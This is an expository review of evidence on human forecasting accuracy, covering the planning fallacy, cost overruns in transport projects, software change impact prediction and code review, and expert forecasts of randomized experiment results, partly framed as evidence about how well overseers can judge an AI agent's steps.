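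Kahneman and Tversky doubted that adding a safety margin would correct underestimates, because people start from the planned figure and stay too close to it. They also thought that knowing a project in detail, or being deeply involved in it, can make it seem unique and past projects seem irrelevant. The wording of the question may also matter. Asking what a new product will cost makes people think about its components, while asking by what percentage it will exceed its budget reminds them of other products that went over budget.

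The accuracy of the outside view depends on which past cases the forecaster chooses for comparison. A publisher could compare a new novel with the author's earlier books, with books on the same topic or with all hardback novels, and get three different forecasts. Some projects have no close precedents. Kahneman and Tversky had not systematically tested their procedure for using past cases, an early form of what forecasters now call reference class forecasting.

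### Students predicting when they will finish

Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an undergraduate thesis. They asked each student for a best estimate of the submission date, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

| Prediction | Days predicted | Days taken | Students who met it |
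|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Half the students missed even the worst-case dates.

But students who predicted a later date generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Correcting the predictions with the best-fitting straight line would give them a skill of 0.77² ≈ 0.59 relative to always predicting the average. That figure is optimistic because the line is fitted to the same 33 students, but it shows that predictions can have a large bias and still rank cases well.

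The predictions were less informative for everyday tasks that students meant to complete within a week. School assignments took an average of 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The correlation between predicted and actual times was only 0.36 for assignments and 0.48 for other tasks. Students were on average 74% certain that they would finish an assignment on time, but they did so for 37% of assignments.

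These students had little reason to lie. Buehler and colleagues told some of them beforehand that the study would check their accuracy, and their predictions were just as optimistic as the other students'. In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% about past experiences and 3% about possible problems.

The next experiment tested whether thinking about the past would help people predict when they would finish a task. In it, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group recalled how long before the deadline they usually finished such assignments. Another group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern and described how that might happen. The control group made its predictions first.

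| Group | Days predicted | Days taken | Average miss in days | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Connected the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering past assignments made no detectable difference. Connecting them to the new assignment removed the students' optimistic bias, but their average error stayed the same because some became too pessimistic. It isn't clear that using past experience caused the change, since the students who made the connection also had to imagine finishing later than they had hoped, and that alone may have made them more cautious.

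Their memories were also a poor guide, and predictions based on them would have been much too pessimistic. The students said that they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, which would have meant about day nine on average, but they finished this assignment in under seven days.

This experiment isolates the effect of time horizon unusually well, because Buehler and colleagues gave all the students the same task and assigned their deadlines at random. The students' predictions were off by an average of 1.1 days with a one-week deadline and 2.7 days with a two-week deadline. The students with more time also took longer to finish, 9.1 days compared with 4.3. The average error was therefore 26% of the time taken with the shorter deadline and 30% with the longer one, so error grew roughly in proportion to the time taken.

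In the last experiment, other students predicted when members of the control group would finish. These observers knew the deadline and the person's own prediction, and also saw the person's written thoughts, past record or both. They predicted that the tutorial would take 8.5 days, while the control group had predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. The observers' predictions were off by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the control group's own, though this difference could be due to chance. An overseer of somebody else's plan may therefore be less optimistic than the planner but no more accurate.

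All these experiments measured when people finished, which depends heavily on when they started. An hour's work took the students a week because they had other things to do. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) distinguishes the amount of work a task needs from its completion date. Someone who correctly estimates that a report needs ten hours of work can still miss the Friday she expected to finish it by.

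### Overruns on large projects

Large construction projects involve many more people than a student thesis, which has a single author, and more can go wrong. Unlike a thesis, they also have budgets, and their costs are often on public record.

The best-known records come from the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, whose original 2002 study covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries, including roads, bridges, tunnels and railways. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of transport projects cost more than estimated, with an average overrun of 28% after adjusting for inflation. It also reports that later datasets of 806 and 2,062 projects confirmed these results, and that estimates had not improved over the 86 years its data cover.

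Overruns are larger for some other kinds of project. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite average overruns of 252% for the Summer Olympics and 135% for the Winter Olympics, and report that no Games cost less than predicted. The fixed opening date may contribute, because organisers who fall behind can't postpone the event and have to spend more. The Sydney Opera House had a budget of $7 million in 1957 and was supposed to open in 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. People tell this story because it is extreme, so it is weak evidence about the typical project.

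But extreme cases strongly affect the average. Cost overruns have a long upper tail, since a project can't cost less than nothing but can cost many times its budget. If nine projects go 10% over budget and a tenth goes 190% over, the average overrun is 28%, although the typical one is 10%. A government with hundreds of such projects could add 28% to every budget and have about enough money overall. A town that added 28% to the budget for a single bridge would probably have money left over, but it might run out long before the bridge was finished.

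The size of the overrun also depends on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Suppose a city approves a tram line at $100 million, signs contracts for $120 million two years later and ends up paying $130 million. The overrun is 30% relative to the approved estimate and about 8% relative to the contract price. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the earlier estimate because they want to know how well informed the people who approved the project were. Their critics Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the contract price, which gives smaller overruns on average. The earlier estimate is more relevant to a study of foresight because it covers a longer horizon and is the one people acted on when they decided to build.

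### The dispute over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object that Flyvbjerg's sample doesn't represent all transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree but think the true figures are worse, partly because well-managed projects keep better records and managers with large overruns have a reason to hide them. That is plausible, but the bias could also go the other way if auditors and researchers take more interest in projects that went wrong.

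The critics cite counter-evidence from a study of Australian projects by the Grattan Institute, a think tank. The study's two datasets gave very different results.

| Dataset | Projects | Share over budget | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg's transport projects | 258 | 86% | 28% |
| Grattan, collected by its own researchers | 51 | 65% | 52% |
| Grattan, from a consultancy's database | 542 | 34% | 24% |

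Flyvbjerg and colleagues give good reasons to distrust the low figures. The Grattan researchers assumed that the 68% of projects without early cost data had no early overruns, and that a project was on budget if they found no public evidence of an overrun. They also removed 56 projects from the consultancy's data because their overruns were larger than any in the smaller dataset. All three choices lower the measured overrun. The researchers mostly measured overruns from the award of the main contracts.

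Love's own earlier study found that 55 of 58 Australian transport projects had exceeded their contract price, so overruns are almost certainly much more common than underruns. The exact figure of 86% is less certain, because it comes from projects whose data happened to be available.

### Why estimates are too low

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute overruns to honest optimism and deliberate understatement, which they say can occur together. Their evidence for understatement comes largely from interviews. One planner admitted to the researcher Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly lowered the cost estimate and raised the expected passenger numbers for a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the forecasts proved wrong, the politician blamed the staff who had made them.

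Interviews like this show that some planners understate costs on purpose, but they don't show how often this happens. If a planner knows the real cost and reports a lower one, the overrun is evidence about honesty and incentives rather than foresight. The student experiments are better evidence of honest optimism, though predicting how long one's own homework will take is very different from estimating the cost of a tunnel for an engineering firm.

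Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argue that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low, which is clearly not what happened. This argument is weaker than it seems, because some honest mistakes, such as adding up the most likely cost of each of 20 parts, almost always err in the same direction.

Selection can also make honest, unbiased estimates look optimistic. Suppose ten firms bid for a job that will cost $100 million. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of $10 million. The lowest of the ten will be about $85 million on average. If the client picks that bid and the job costs $100 million, the overrun is about 18%.

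Competition between bidders can't directly explain Flyvbjerg's figures, because he measures from the decision to build, which usually comes before bidding. But governments also choose between projects, and a project is more likely to win approval if its cost is underestimated. This would fit Flyvbjerg's observation that the projects that look best on paper have the highest overruns. For the same reason, an overseer who always approves the step with the highest predicted value will tend to be disappointed, even if her predictions are unbiased across all the steps she considered.

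*Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* gives several reasons why a large estimation error on software projects need not mean poor estimating skill, including selection, unavoidable uncertainty, and mistakes in recording the actual cost.

The critics put more weight on complexity and on changes in scope (what the project is supposed to deliver). Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that these raise costs but argue that planners underestimate them in project after project and should have learned to allow for them. This is a fair point about changes that happen on most projects, since a planner can set money aside for difficult ground without knowing where it will be.

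A cost increase is less convincing evidence of a forecasting error when the client has changed the project. If a city adds two stations to its tram line halfway through construction, the original estimate was for a line without them. That line will never be built, so nobody will find out whether the estimate was accurate, and it would be a mistake to count the whole increase as a forecasting error.

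Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, argue that the data used to attribute overruns to the planning fallacy rest on methodological artefacts. They are right that records of budgets and final costs can't establish this explanation alone, because the records would look much the same if planners were optimistic, if planners were lying, or if governments favoured underestimated projects.

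### Whether larger tasks have larger errors

If complexity makes foresight harder, large projects should exceed their estimates by a greater percentage than small ones. Studies disagree about whether they do, and Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error*, traced the disagreement to how the studies measured size. Studies that used actual cost reported that percentage overruns increase with size, while those that used estimated cost reported a decrease or no change.

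Ten imaginary tasks show how this can happen. The estimates are right for six tasks, two each of 10, 20 and 30 hours. The estimates for the other four are each wrong by 10 hours. One task estimated at 10 hours takes 20, one estimated at 20 takes 10, another estimated at 20 takes 30, and one estimated at 30 takes 20. The estimates and the actual times both add up to 200 hours, so there is no bias overall.

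| Tasks in the group | Average estimate (hours) | Average actual time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Took 10 hours | 13.3 | 10 |
| Took 20 hours | 20 | 20 |
| Took 30 hours | 26.7 | 30 |
| Estimated at 10 hours | 10 | 13.3 |
| Estimated at 20 hours | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated at 30 hours | 30 | 26.7 |

The first three rows seem to show that people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, while the last three, which describe the same ten tasks, seem to show the opposite. Both patterns result from regression towards the mean. When estimates and actual times are imperfectly correlated, the tasks that are most extreme on one measure are, on average, less extreme on the other. The same thing happened when researchers grouped dying patients by how long they lived instead of by how long their doctors expected them to live.

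Grouping by estimate is again the fairer test. It implies that the imaginary estimator should say 13.3 hours instead of 10, and 26.7 instead of 30. Kahneman and Tversky recommended this correction for intuitive predictions in general, which they thought were usually too extreme. For example, an editor who thinks a manuscript is among the best 5% she has seen shouldn't predict sales in the top 5%, because her impressions are an unreliable guide to sales.

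The correction would make the estimates more accurate but make the estimator look worse to anyone who groups tasks by actual time. Her average estimate would rise from 13.3 to 15.6 hours for the 10-hour tasks and fall from 26.7 to 24.4 hours for the 30-hour tasks. Overestimating short tasks and underestimating long ones can therefore result from good judgement under uncertainty, without any optimism.

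Experiments can avoid the grouping problem because the researcher decides how large each task is. Jørgensen and colleagues consider experiments more reliable than project records, and conclude that they suggest more underestimation as tasks get larger. But these experiments cover only small tasks. Regression may also still affect their results, because someone who is unsure how long a task will take has good reason to keep her estimate close to the typical time. It remains unclear whether the percentage error is inherently larger on a $1 billion railway than on a $10 million road.

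## Predicting what a software change will affect

Programmers' predictions about software changes are the field evidence closest to an overseer's judgement of one step by an AI agent. A software change is a single action, whereas a late railway results from thousands of decisions, and its cost record is weak evidence about any one of them. The company's records contain the exact lines that a change altered, a colleague often judges the change before it takes effect, and it can cause failures in parts of the system that neither the programmer nor the colleague looked at.

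### How an edit breaks a distant program

A company runs an internal shop for office supplies and stores the prices in euros. A programmer decides to store them in cents, which avoids rounding errors. She converts the old prices and edits two functions:

```
def save_price(item, euros):
    prices[item] = euros * 100     # used to store euros

def show_price(item):
    return prices[item] / 100      # used to return prices[item]
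```

The purchasing department has a separate program, written by another team, that reads the same table of prices:

```
def needs_approval(item):
    return prices[item] > 500      # unchanged, still expects euros
```

The shop still works after the change. But the next time somebody orders a €20 mouse, the purchasing program reads the price as 2000 and sends the order to a manager for approval. Nothing in that program calls `save_price`, so a search for the function's name would not have found the problem.

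A dependency exists when one part of a system relies on another. Here the purchasing program depends on `save_price` through shared data. In *Impact Analysis*, Jönsson and Lindvall define a ripple effect as the effect that changing some parts of a system has on other parts, and a side effect as unintended behaviour that results from the change. The need to edit `needs_approval` is a ripple effect, and the pointless request to the manager is a side effect.

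Change impact analysis can mean either identifying a change's potential consequences or estimating what programmers will have to modify to make it. A developer planning a change predicts which parts she will have to edit, while a reviewer can already see the edits and predicts what they will break.

Researchers usually score both kinds of prediction by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the named parts that the change affected, and recall is the share of the affected parts that the person named. If a reviewer names four parts, three of them correctly, and the change affects ten, her precision is 75% and her recall is 30%.

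### Developers who named too few classes

*How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) followed an industrial project for four years. As part of their normal work on two releases, the developers went through the new requirements and named the classes they would have to change. A class is a unit of code that combines data with the functions that use it.

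Jönsson and Lindvall give the counts from Lindvall's study of a 136-class system at the telecom company Ericsson. Ericsson used the predictions to estimate costs and choose which requirements to implement.

| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Not named | 64 | 42 | 106 |
| Total | 94 | 42 | 136 |

The developers' precision was 100%, but their recall was only 32%. The perfect precision is a little less impressive than it sounds, because 30 classes picked at random would have included about 21 that changed. The developers were right about 53% of all classes, changed and unchanged. Predicting that every class would change would have been right for about 69%, though nobody could have known beforehand that the changes would spread so far.

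For individual requirements, up to seven times as many classes changed as the developers had predicted. The developers also misjudged how requirements compared, since some that looked small had a large impact and vice versa.

The developers didn't know how incomplete their predictions were. *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) reports that the developers felt sure about their predictions of the number of classes and less sure about the hours of work. They got their information mostly by asking knowledgeable colleagues and consulted design documents far less often.

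*Leveraging Historical Associations between Requirements and Source Code* reports much better figures for Lindvall and Sandahl's study, with an average recall of 0.76 and precision of 0.96. An average over requirements or releases can differ from a total, but a recall that high is hard to reconcile with 30 classes out of 94. The lower figure seems safer because it comes from a chapter that Lindvall co-wrote and that gives the full counts. In both sets of figures, the developers' main error was leaving classes out.

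Some of the missing classes may reflect changed plans rather than poor foresight. The developers made their predictions before designing the changes and didn't have to follow their original proposals. A reviewer who reads finished code doesn't face this uncertainty.

Jönsson and Lindvall describe developers' predictions as optimistic because they tend to include only the minimum work. They recommend adding a conservative prediction that includes everything that might change, and they expect the truth to lie between the two. But a conservative prediction can cover so much of the system that developers often refuse to believe it.

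### Expecting trouble on a single task

Developers may sense that a change is dangerous even when they can't list everything it will affect. In *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2002) tested this with 54 programmers who maintained software at a Norwegian company. They asked each programmer to read a task description and say whether they knew how to solve the task, answering "yes" only if they thought major unexpected problems were very unlikely. As soon as the task was finished, they asked whether any such problems had occurred. Programmers reported them in 18 cases, and unexpected ripple effects were among the most common types.

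Jørgensen and Sjøberg counted "yes" as a prediction of no major problems, and "maybe" or "no" as a prediction of problems. By this count, the programmers were right 31 times, too optimistic 10 times and too pessimistic 13 times. They made 23 errors, and always predicting "no major problems" would have produced 18, so their skill was −0.28.

This count is too harsh, because someone who answers "maybe" may think the chance of a major problem is only 20%. A fairer test is whether problems were more common when the programmer lacked confidence. The published data also allow the same comparison for change size and the programmer's familiarity with the code.

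| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Share with major unexpected problems |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer was confident | 33 | 30% |
| Programmer was not confident | 21 | 38% |
| Change of fewer than 75 lines | 33 | 24% |
| Change of 75 lines or more | 21 | 48% |
| Programmer had helped to develop that part | 21 | 19% |
| Programmer had not | 33 | 42% |

Size distinguished risky tasks from safe ones better than the programmers' confidence did. The comparison is biased in favour of size, because Jørgensen and Sjøberg measured it after the work was done and chose the 75-line limit using the same data. But reviewers could use such a rule, because they see the finished change and can count its lines.

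Familiarity with the code seems to have prevented problems without improving predictions. Programmers who had helped develop the part they were changing ran into fewer major problems, but their predictions were right 57% of the time, compared with 58% for the others. More years of experience didn't detectably improve predictions either. The study covered only 54 tasks, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and chance could explain part of the differences in the table.

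Jørgensen and Sjøberg think the programmers failed to learn because they had little useful feedback on their predictions. They could see that a task had gone badly, but not which features of the task they should have taken as warnings. The programmers may also have had an incentive to sound confident. In follow-up studies, other software professionals judged confident predictors to be more knowledgeable, even when less confident ones were clearly more accurate.

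### Tracing effects with tools

Few developers use special tools to predict what a change will affect. In a survey reported in *On The Gap Between Software Maintenance Theory and Practitioners' Approaches* (2021), 46% of practitioners said they explored the code manually, guided by what they already knew about it. Another 32% said they explored it manually but didn't always have that knowledge, and 11% said they used tools.

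A call graph shows which functions call which others. In the price example, it would lead from `save_price` to every function that calls it, but it would miss `needs_approval`. Program slicing follows values to find the code that a changed value can influence. It could find `needs_approval` if both functions were in one program, but a slicing tool that analyses one program at a time cannot trace the price through a database into another program. Jönsson and Lindvall give a similar warning about web applications, whose parts often have few direct connections but share a lot of data.

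Another method looks for files that programmers have often changed together. It can connect two programs even if no tool can trace a path between them, but only if somebody has edited both before. It would miss the purchasing program if this were the first change to how the shop stores prices.

Following every indirect dependency can produce a list of possibly affected items that is too long to be useful. Jönsson and Lindvall give an example with six connected items in which each one affects all the others, directly or indirectly. A tool can shorten the list by ignoring distant connections, but it may leave out some that matter.

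*A comparison of programmers' opinions in change impact analysis* (Tóth, 2010) compared several tools with 11 programmers, most of them students. The programmers examined an unfamiliar Java program with 30 classes and identified what a change to each of seven functions could affect. One programmer found 6 dependencies and another found 39, so their judgements were very noisy.

On average, the programmers found 22% of the dependencies in the call graph and 12% of those found by slicing. Tóth concludes that they followed the order in which the program runs but neglected the movement of data, which caused the trouble in the price example. The programmers also named some dependencies that none of the tools found. Nobody made the changes, so the study can't show whether the programmers or the tools were right. Slicing shows only that a change could have an effect in a given place, not that it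 would.

Tóth then showed the programmers a combined list of what the tools and other programmers had found. They now accepted 49% of the call-graph dependencies and 36% of those from slicing. Recognising a possible effect may therefore be easier than thinking of it. But part of the increase comes from counting tentative answers, and someone who agreed with every suggestion would have scored 100%.

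Other studies compare tools' predictions with what really happened. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (Musco, Carette and colleagues, 2015) made 6,000 small artificial changes to Java programs and predicted which tests would fail. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) evaluates RIPPLE, a tool based on a language model. Given one changed function, RIPPLE predicts which other functions programmers changed at the same time.

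| Predictor | What it predicted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson developers | Classes that would change | 100% | 32% |
| Musco and colleagues' tool | Tests that would fail | 74% | 85% |
| RIPPLE, using GPT-4o | Functions changed together | 28% | 36% |

These figures can't be used to rank people against tools, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. At Ericsson, 69% of classes changed, so random guesses would have had a precision of 69%. If a program has 5,000 functions and a typical change affects five of them, random guesses would have a precision of 0.1%, so a precision of 28% would be a large improvement. RIPPLE's result comes from an older language model, so newer ones may do better.

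Musco and colleagues' results cover only effects that a test can detect. In the price example, if no test ran the shop and the purchasing program together, every test could pass while the mouse order still went to the manager.

### Visible faults and distant consequences

In code review, another programmer reads a change before it becomes part of the main system. She usually looks at a "diff", which shows the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code. If the programmer in the price example had multiplied by 10 instead of 100, a careful reviewer could have noticed that the two edited functions disagreed. She couldn't have found the problem in the purchasing program from the diff, because the diff didn't include that program's code.

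Experiments with planted faults usually need faults that participants have a fair chance of finding. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), participants reviewed a change with one of two security flaws. One version of the change put unchecked user input into a database command, and the other accepted an amount without checking whether it was within sensible limits. The changed code contained everything a reviewer needed to spot either flaw. Participants who didn't think they had found the flaw were asked to look again, which helps distinguish people who overlooked it from those who couldn't recognise it.

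This is a good test of how carefully people read code and whether they know about security flaws, but it doesn't test whether they can foresee effects elsewhere in the code. To test that, researchers would have to plant a change that looks correct in the diff but causes a failure in a file the reviewer must think to open.

A study at a company that made mobile-phone software provides some evidence about distant effects. For *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes*, Shihab, Hassan and colleagues added a menu to the form that developers filled in when they submitted a change. Over a year, more than 450 developers used it to make over 7,000 judgements about whether a change was risky, meaning that it needed extra review or testing. They made these judgements before anyone knew how the changes would turn out.

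The developers were generally good at marking bug-introducing changes as risky, but they made more mistakes when a change had many related changes. This fits the idea that consequences are harder to predict when several parts have to work together, though such changes may also differ in other ways.

Shihab and colleagues also built statistical models to identify risky changes. The best indicators included how much code a change added, the number of previous bugs in the affected files, and the developer's experience. The models found more than 67% of the risky changes. Their precision was 87% better than random selection with a model for each developer and 37% better with one for each team.

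Those improvements are relative, so if 10% of changes were risky, random selection would have a precision of 10% and the two kinds of model only about 19% and 14%. The models also learned to reproduce the developers' own judgements of risk, so their accuracy doesn't show how well they would predict harm.

Shihab and colleagues cite a study of four operating systems in which 15% to 24% of bug fixes were incorrect and affected users. The developers who made the incorrect fixes usually didn't know enough about the code they were changing. This is consistent with the Norwegian finding that familiarity didn't improve predictions, because a programmer who knows the code can make fewer mistakes and still be unable to tell which of her changes will fail.

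### Reviewing code written by AI agents

A person who reviews an AI agent's code is already close to overseeing the agent. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The reviewers may have found more problems in the AI-generated code, or they may have needed more discussion to understand it. The number of rounds doesn't show whether they noticed effects outside the diff.

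In the same study, developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, because a developer may reject a correct warning or accept a harmful suggestion. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code, which could make later changes harder to predict.

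*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having people review AI-written code is a dead end. It claims that reviewers are good at finding superficial problems but unreliable at finding deep logical ones, and that they can't keep up with the code agents produce. The argument about volume is plausible even for reviewers with excellent foresight. If agents double the number of changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets half as much attention or waits longer.

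Human weaknesses justify the paper's conclusion that agents should take over reviewing only if agents are better at finding the faults that matter. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested eight AI review agents and a commercial one on real defects, and the best found about a third. Showing whether people would do better would require human reviewers to examine the same changes. A benchmark of known defects also leaves out any that nobody has discovered yet.

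### Predictions that nobody writes down

A reviewer who approves a change is making a prediction, but she rarely records it. She may think the change has a 1% chance of failing, or a 20% chance and that the risk is worth taking. If the change fails, the record contains only her approval and the failure, which isn't enough to measure her calibration or tell whether she foresaw the problem.

Records of incidents and defects also leave out changes that reviewers rejected and harm that nobody traced back to a change. If managers approve the unnecessary requests in the price example without complaining, the company may never record a defect. Studies that start from failures can't show how many similar changes reviewers correctly judged to be safe.

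Even the written warnings that Shihab and colleagues collected are difficult to score. Developers could leave the menu blank, and on average they judged the risk of only a little over 40% of their changes. A correct warning could also look like a false alarm if it led to extra testing that caught the fault before release.

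## Predicting the results of randomized experiments

When a reviewer rejects a software change, nobody finds out what it would have done. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by trying both options. A company might show a new checkout page to 10,000 customers picked at random and the old page to another 10,000. If 5.4% of the first group and 5.0% of the second buy something, the estimated effect of the new page is 0.4 percentage points. Because the groups are random, the second shows what the first would have done without the change.

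Experiments are the most direct test of conditional forecasts. A forecaster reads a description of an action and predicts its effect, and researchers compare the prediction with the measured effect. The economist David Rhys Bernard calls these "impact" forecasts in his Manifund funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, and notes that researchers have rarely studied them.

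The measured effect is itself only an estimate. With 10,000 customers in each group, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so a second run of the same test could easily give 0.1 or 0.7. If this measurement error is unrelated to the forecast, then

expected squared error against the measured effect = squared error against the true effect + variance of the measurement

Even someone who knew the true effect exactly would have an expected squared error of about 0.1 here. Small experiments therefore make forecasters look less accurate than they are.

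### Ranking actions and estimating their effects

A forecaster can be good at ranking actions but bad at estimating their effects, or the reverse. In an invented example, five programmes raise employment by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points.

| Forecaster | Predicted effects | Mean squared error | Skill against "no effect" | Ranks the programmes correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 16 | −1.67 | Yes |
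| Cautious | 2 for all | 2 | 0.67 | No |
| "No effect" | 0 for all | 6 | 0 | No |

A government that can fund only one programme should ask the optimistic forecaster which to choose, but it should ask the cautious forecaster whether any of them is worth the cost.

Errors can also cancel out in the forecast of an outcome but distort the forecast of an effect. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) gives an example from an experiment by Alain Cohn and colleagues, who handed "lost" wallets to strangers and counted how many were returned. Economists predicted return rates of 69% for wallets without money, 69% for wallets with $13 and 66% for wallets with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists predicted the rate for the $94 wallets exactly, but they expected the $94 to lower the return rate by 3 percentage points compared with no money, and it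 raised the rate by 27.

Individual experts do better than chance at choosing between policies, and averaging their forecasts makes the choices much more accurate. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, which tested interventions such as psychotherapy and soft-skills training. Individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, a skill of 0.30 relative to guessing. Averaging the forecasts of 30 experts identified the better policy 86% of the time, a skill of 0.72, and averaging just ten gave most of that improvement.

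So most of the individual experts' ranking errors were probably noise. But the 86% comes from only seven experiments, and a different seven might have been harder to predict. Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers containing forecasts of research results and reported more cautiously that some ways of combining forecasts beat random guessing when choosing between policies.

### Button presses and gym visits

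DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked people to forecast how much effort workers recruited online would put into a dull task. The workers earned points by alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes. Groups of workers were given different motivations, including payment per point, a payment to charity and a comparison with other workers.

According to VoxEU, 208 of the 314 researchers whom DellaVigna and Pope contacted gave complete forecasts. They saw the results of three treatments with different rates of pay and predicted the average score in the other 15. Their average forecast closely matched the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with this kind of setting made no difference to accuracy.

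Experts as a group beat non-experts at predicting the scores, but not at ranking the treatments. Perhaps their knowledge helped them judge how much a given incentive matters, while anyone could guess the ranking from knowing people. This is close to the easiest case for foresight, because the horizon was ten minutes, each worker acted alone, and the three known results gave forecasters a good idea of the scale.

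Forecasters did much worse in a study of exercise. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science*, tested 54 four-week digital programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Small teams of scientists designed the programmes, and the study compared them all by weekly gym visits. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout.

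Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. According to Collins in *What we learn when we test everything*, they also overestimated the effects, and their predictions were unrelated to the results.

But some of the failure comes from the test. The programmes were similar, and when true effects are close together, measurement error helps determine which programme ranks first. Even someone who knew the true effects exactly would have misranked many of the 54. The key-pressing task was easier to forecast partly because paying people and encouraging them have such different effects. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that people are better at predicting work than exercise.

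### What happens to ideas that somebody believed in

The scientists who designed the gym programmes presumably expected them to work, but fewer than half clearly did. Technology companies have a much larger record of this kind, because they routinely test changes to their websites on randomly chosen users. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, and his colleagues reported that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made things worse. On mature products such as the Bing search engine, the success rate was about 10% to 20%.

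The share of tested ideas that succeed is a poor measure of product teams' judgement, so it doesn't show that they are wrong two thirds of the time. One reason is that nobody recorded how confident the teams were. When a test costs little and a success earns millions, an idea with a 20% chance of helping is well worth trying, and a team that tries five such ideas and has one success has judged well.

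Tests also miss small improvements. Suppose 50 out of 100 ideas really help, and the tests detect 60% of those. The company will count 30 successes, plus about one false positive from the other 50, so a team that is right half the time will appear to be right less than a third of the time.

The success rate also depends on which ideas get tested. Companies may fix obvious faults without a test, and they drop ideas that everyone thinks are bad, so they mainly test ideas whose value is uncertain. A mature product has already used up its easy improvements, which may be why Bing's success rate was lower. We therefore can't infer much from that rate about whether Bing's engineers had worse foresight than other people at Microsoft. The results do show that a proposer's belief in a change is weak evidence that it will help.

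### Why "no effect" is hard to beat

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) has the broadest evidence on human forecasts of experiments. It covers all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website where researchers collect predictions of their results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the real effect.

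Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. If the same holds for an overseer, her confidence would be a bad guide to which of her ratings to trust.

Publication bias could account for much of the overestimation. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and experts learn what to expect by reading journals. If a programme's true effect is 2 points and many trials each estimate it with a standard error of 2, about one in six will find a significant benefit, and those estimates will average about 5. An expert who has read only the published trials might therefore predict 5 for the next one. That prediction accurately summarises the literature, but it is further from the true effect than a prediction of zero.

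Evans and colleagues found that new results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than they differed significantly from zero. This may be partly because social science experiments often have small effects, so a forecast of "no effect" is often nearly right.

Overestimation is at least easy to correct. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to shrink forecasts towards zero and give more weight to people with a good record. The usual formula for shrinking a forecast, when effects vary around zero, is

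best estimate = forecast × *V* ÷ (*V* + *N*)

where *V* is the variance of true effects and *N* is the variance of the forecast's noise. If the two are equal, a forecast of 10 becomes 5. This improves the estimates but not the choice between programmes, because their order stays the same.

Experts have some sense of which published results to distrust. When other researchers repeated earlier experiments, forecasts of whether the results would hold up had a correlation with the outcomes of 0.54 for prediction markets and 0.47 for surveys, according to Evans and colleagues. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that markets had similar predictive power, but concluded that repeating a study is much more informative than forecasting whether its result will hold up.

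### Effects that take years to appear

Randomized experiments should be ideal for measuring how foresight declines with the time horizon, since researchers can measure the same programme's effects after one year and again after ten. Few do, because follow-ups are slow and expensive, and participants move, change their names or die.

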